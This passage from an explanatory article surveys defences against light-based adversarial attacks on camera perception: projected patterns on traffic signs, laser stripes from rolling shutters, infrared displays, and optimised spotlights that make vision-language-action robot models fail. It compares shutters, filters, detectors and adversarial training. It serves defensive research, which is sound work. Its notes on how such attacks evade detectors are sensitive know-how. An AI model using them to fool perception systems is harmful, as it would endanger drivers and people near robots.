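The floodlight's brightest setting was 600 lux, roughly three quarters of what the projector supplied. Lighting a sign 60 centimetres across to that level takes only about 180 lumens if all the light lands on the sign, which is less than an ordinary household bulb produces. But a stronger projector would require a stronger floodlight, and the floodlight in this experiment may have caused some of one classifier's errors.

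Changing the surface is harder. Lovisotto and colleagues say traffic signs are easy targets because they reflect so much light, but signs have to reflect headlights well for drivers to read them at night. If a defender shines a fixed pattern of light on an object, an attacker could photograph the object under that pattern and treat the pattern as part of the ambient light. A pattern that changed unpredictably would be harder to allow for.

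### Changes to the camera

Each of these changes blocks a particular route from the light source to the picture and leaves others open.

| Change | Attack it addresses | What can still work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shutter | Stripes from a flickering lamp or laser | Projected patterns, lens ghosts, infrared | A more expensive sensor |
| Shuffled row timing | Stripes | The same | A new sensor design |
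| Longer exposure | Stripes | Projected patterns, spinning infrared displays | Motion blur |
| Infrared filter | Infrared light | All visible light | A poorer view in the dark |
| Second camera | Attacks computed for one camera | Patterns that work from several views | Hardware, and a rule for disagreements |

A laser aimed at the lens can't produce stripes in a camera with a global shutter. It can still blind the camera, as *They See Me Rollin'* points out, but blinding is much easier to detect. In one comparison, the researchers measured how much each video frame differed from the one before and set an alarm threshold just high enough that normal frames never triggered it. The alarm caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the stripe attacks. Cameras with global shutters cost more because they need extra memory or a different type of sensor, and replacing cameras already in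 use costs even more.

Guo and colleagues propose keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in a shuffled or random order. If the lamp is bright for the first half of the exposure sequence and dark for the second, the bright rows are scattered across the picture instead of forming a band. The light still reaches the sensor, and the researchers did not test whether classifiers are more accurate with scattered lines than with a band. Moving objects would have ragged edges, because neighbouring rows would record them at different moments.

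A longer exposure blurs stripes away at no expense, but it also blurs motion. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 centimetres in 1/1000 of a second and 5.6 centimetres in 1/250. A small increase in exposure can help the attacker. When the laser in *They See Me Rollin'* shone into the lens, it hid more objects at an exposure of 200 microseconds than at 32, because each row collected more of the laser's light. Much longer exposures also help an attacker who uses the spinning infrared display that Kühr and colleagues built.

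The infrared filter that defeated this display requires no change to the classifier. It is the best-supported defence in this group, but Kühr and colleagues warn that fitting filters to cars already on the road may be impractical.

A second camera with a different lens, exposure or height would usually escape an attack timed for the first, according to Guo and colleagues. But some driving systems rank their cameras. Baidu's Apollo system gives priority to a telephoto camera for reading traffic lights and keeps a wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera. The system also needs a way to choose between two cameras that give different results. If the pattern is projected onto the object itself, images from both cameras may get the same wrong label, since some projected patterns work from many viewpoints.

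Guo and colleagues also suggest checking signs against a detailed digital map. This would catch a misclassified stop sign, whatever kind of light caused the error. But such maps are expensive to make and update, and they may not include temporary signs at roadworks.

### Finding the attack in the picture

A detector examines the picture and flags signs of an attack. Lovisotto and colleagues tested their projections against SentiNet, a detector designed for stickers and other physical attacks. SentiNet finds the region of the picture that most influenced the classifier, pastes it onto ordinary pictures and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label. A sticker that makes the classifier label a stop sign as a warning sign will often do the same to other pictures, whereas a piece of a normal sign rarely does.

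The projections evaded SentiNet in 93 to 100 per cent of the frames tested, across two sign classifiers and five light levels. A projection covers the whole sign, so the attack is not concentrated in a small region, and SentiNet's scores looked like those of normal pictures. SentiNet's original method for finding influential regions divided these small pictures into only 4 by 4 blocks, but Lovisotto and colleagues had replaced it with a more precise one for that reason, so coarse blocks did not cause the failure.

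Attack detectors built for one kind of light do better. *They See Me Rollin'* adds a small network to the first layer of an object detector and trains it to recognise stripes. The network classified 98.8 to 99.6 per cent of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost nothing to the computing time. Depending on the object detector, it missed 7 to 32 attacks and raised up to 11 false alarms. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3,560 frames in about two minutes, so a car would have to combine several frames before reacting. All the stripes came from the same camera model and were pasted onto recorded video.

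Kühr and colleagues use a simple rule to detect infrared light. Their sensor shows infrared as magenta, so they check for more very bright red and blue values than green ones near a saturated area. The rule detected 55 to 99 per cent of the attacks, depending on the set-up, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal pictures. Those pictures came from the same few test scenes, and some of the tail lights and neon signs in a city at night might also trigger the rule. It would also need adjusting for every type of sensor.

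A car that detects an attack still has to identify the sign. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) therefore describes SafeSign, a program that repaints the parts of a sign's image covered by patches of light before the image reaches the classifier. The program learns from pairs of clean and artificially contaminated signs, and works with an existing classifier without retraining it. A pattern spread over the whole sign may be harder to repair than a patch, because it leaves no clean area to work from.

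*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a way to recover the correct label by attacking the picture again. Many digital attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a tiny second attack against the wrong label usually pushes the picture back to the right one. This worked for at least about 91 per cent of untargeted attacks on image files.

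This method is poorly suited to projected attacks because they need a wide margin to survive capture. In one digital test with photographs, Morimoto and colleagues found that it recovered the correct label in about 92 per cent of cases when a single-step attack aimed for the classifier's second-ranked label. It recovered only 14 to 16 per cent when the attack aimed for the fifth-ranked label, which required a change about ten times as large. The method also treats every picture it receives as adversarial, so it needs a reliable detector to keep it from changing correct labels.

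### Training the classifier

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested two defences that change how the classifier works. One enlarges and shifts each picture by a small random amount before classifying it, to try to disrupt a carefully computed pattern. The other is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. For the second defence, the researchers trained two sign classifiers from scratch on ordinary pictures and on versions altered by FGSM, the single-step digital attack.

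The table gives the percentage of frames in which each classifier missed the stop sign. The figures without a defence are up to 13 percentage points higher than those in the paper's main results.

| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN: no defence | Random resizing | Adversarial training | Lisa-CNN: no defence | Random resizing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96 | 99.55 | 20.23 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.06 |
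| 180 lux | 90.53 | 90.02 | 23.57 | 99.95 | 99.90 | 0.88 |
| 300 lux | 56.51 | 86.78 | 48.18 | 99.81 | 99.98 | 0.00 |
| 440 lux | 56.34 | 82.96 | 40.24 | 98.44 | 99.95 | 0.59 |
| 600 lux | 12.79 | 51.37 | 10.91 | 69.05 | 95.71 | 0.04 |

Random resizing did not help in dim light and made results worse in brighter light. The attack already accounted for changes in size and position, and the classifiers performed poorly on resized images.

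Adversarial training looks far better. It almost eliminated the misses on Lisa-CNN and cut them by about four fifths on Gtsrb-CNN in the dimmest setting, though by much less at 300 lux. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.47 to 98.08 per cent for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90 to 95.55 per cent for Lisa-CNN.

However, the paper's appendix reports that Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained both classifiers without adversarial examples, and none of the projections fooled these versions at any light level. Ordinary retraining therefore worked at least as well as adversarial training, probably because the attacker had computed the patterns for the old weights. So the experiment can't show that learning from adversarial examples made the classifiers more robust.

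#### Why the attacker must know about the defence

Such a test can mislead, as the four-pixel classifier from the first section shows. Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.9, and the original attack moved that score from 0.4 to −0.4 by changing each pixel by 0.1.

Suppose retraining produces the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ − 0.1. The clean picture still scores 0.4. The old attack now lowers the score only to 0.2, so the label stays "stop sign" and the defence seems to work. But an attacker who computes the gradient again will brighten the third pixel and darken the fourth, instead of the reverse, and the score will drop to −0.4, as before. Retraining has changed which attack works, but an attacker can still lower the score by the same amount.

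A fair test therefore gives the attacker the defended model and time to compute a new pattern against it. Detectors need the same test, because an attacker with a copy of one can add its alarm score to the loss and look for a pattern that fools the classifier without triggering the alarm. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an adaptive defender but not an adaptive attacker. Neither *They See Me Rollin'* nor Kühr and colleagues report such a test for their detectors.

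Few defences from 2025 and 2026 deal with projected light. The filter and colour rule from Kühr and colleagues apply to infrared, an alarm for unstable sign labels applies to stripes, and Morimoto and colleagues worked with digital files. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they hardened an image classifier and then computed a new projection against it, so it is not known how much adversarial training helps against a projector.

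### Robustness at the expense of colour

The most thorough recent test of training against hostile light concerns robot control, not image classification. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, July 2026) reported that a single spotlight could make vision-language-action models fail. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm.

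A search program tried 300 combinations of the spotlight's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam width in a simulator. It favoured those that made the arm fail its task and stray far from its normal path, and it needed no access to the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the model SmolVLA completed in one simulated set, with 500 attempts for each figure.

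| Training | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| With varied colour and brightness | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |

Random spotlights caused most of the loss in accuracy, so the model was fragile even without a skilled attacker. Training on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness seemed to solve the problem, and it lowered accuracy in normal light by less than two points.

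Watanabe and colleagues suspected that the model had stopped using colour, so they tested both it and the ordinary version on greyscale pictures. The ordinary version's success rate fell from 81.2 per cent to zero, while the suspect model scored 80.1 per cent, about the same as with colour. The standard test could not reveal the loss because the simulated tasks rarely required telling apart two objects that differed only in colour.

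A test with a real robot arm did reveal it. The task was to pick up either a red ball or a blue ball of the same shape. In normal light, the ordinary model succeeded in 63 of 80 trials and the model trained on altered colours in only 39. In 37 of its 41 failures, the second model took the wrong ball, so it chose the wrong ball almost as often as the right one.

The ChromaGuard defense varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness during training but never shifts the hue. A red ball may become paler or darker, but it stays red, so the image still matches an instruction that mentions a red ball. In theory, the method trains on the worst alteration within these limits, but finding it would take too much computing, so the program draws alterations at random.

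On the real robot, SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 95.0 per cent of the colour trials in normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight, compared with 78.8 and 21.3 per cent after ordinary training. It also did best when the robot had to distinguish red from pink. Versions that held further properties fixed, or varied them less, were no more robust, but none took a ball of the wrong colour in normal light. This suggests that the hue shifts caused the colour blindness.

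The benefit was less clear on a second model, π0.5. It succeeded in 51.3 per cent of colour trials in normal light with ChromaGuard, compared with 47.5 per cent with ordinary training. Nearly all its failures with ChromaGuard involved the wrong colour. Watanabe and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's earlier training, since it often confused the colours without augmentation. They did not test spotlights that change over time or respond to what the robot does.

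Sign classifiers could also stop using colour, since many signs differ in shape and symbol too. The small drop in accuracy that Lovisotto and colleagues measured after adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because the robot model's accuracy fell by a similarly modest amount when it stopped using colour. Running a hardened classifier on greyscale pictures would be a quick check.
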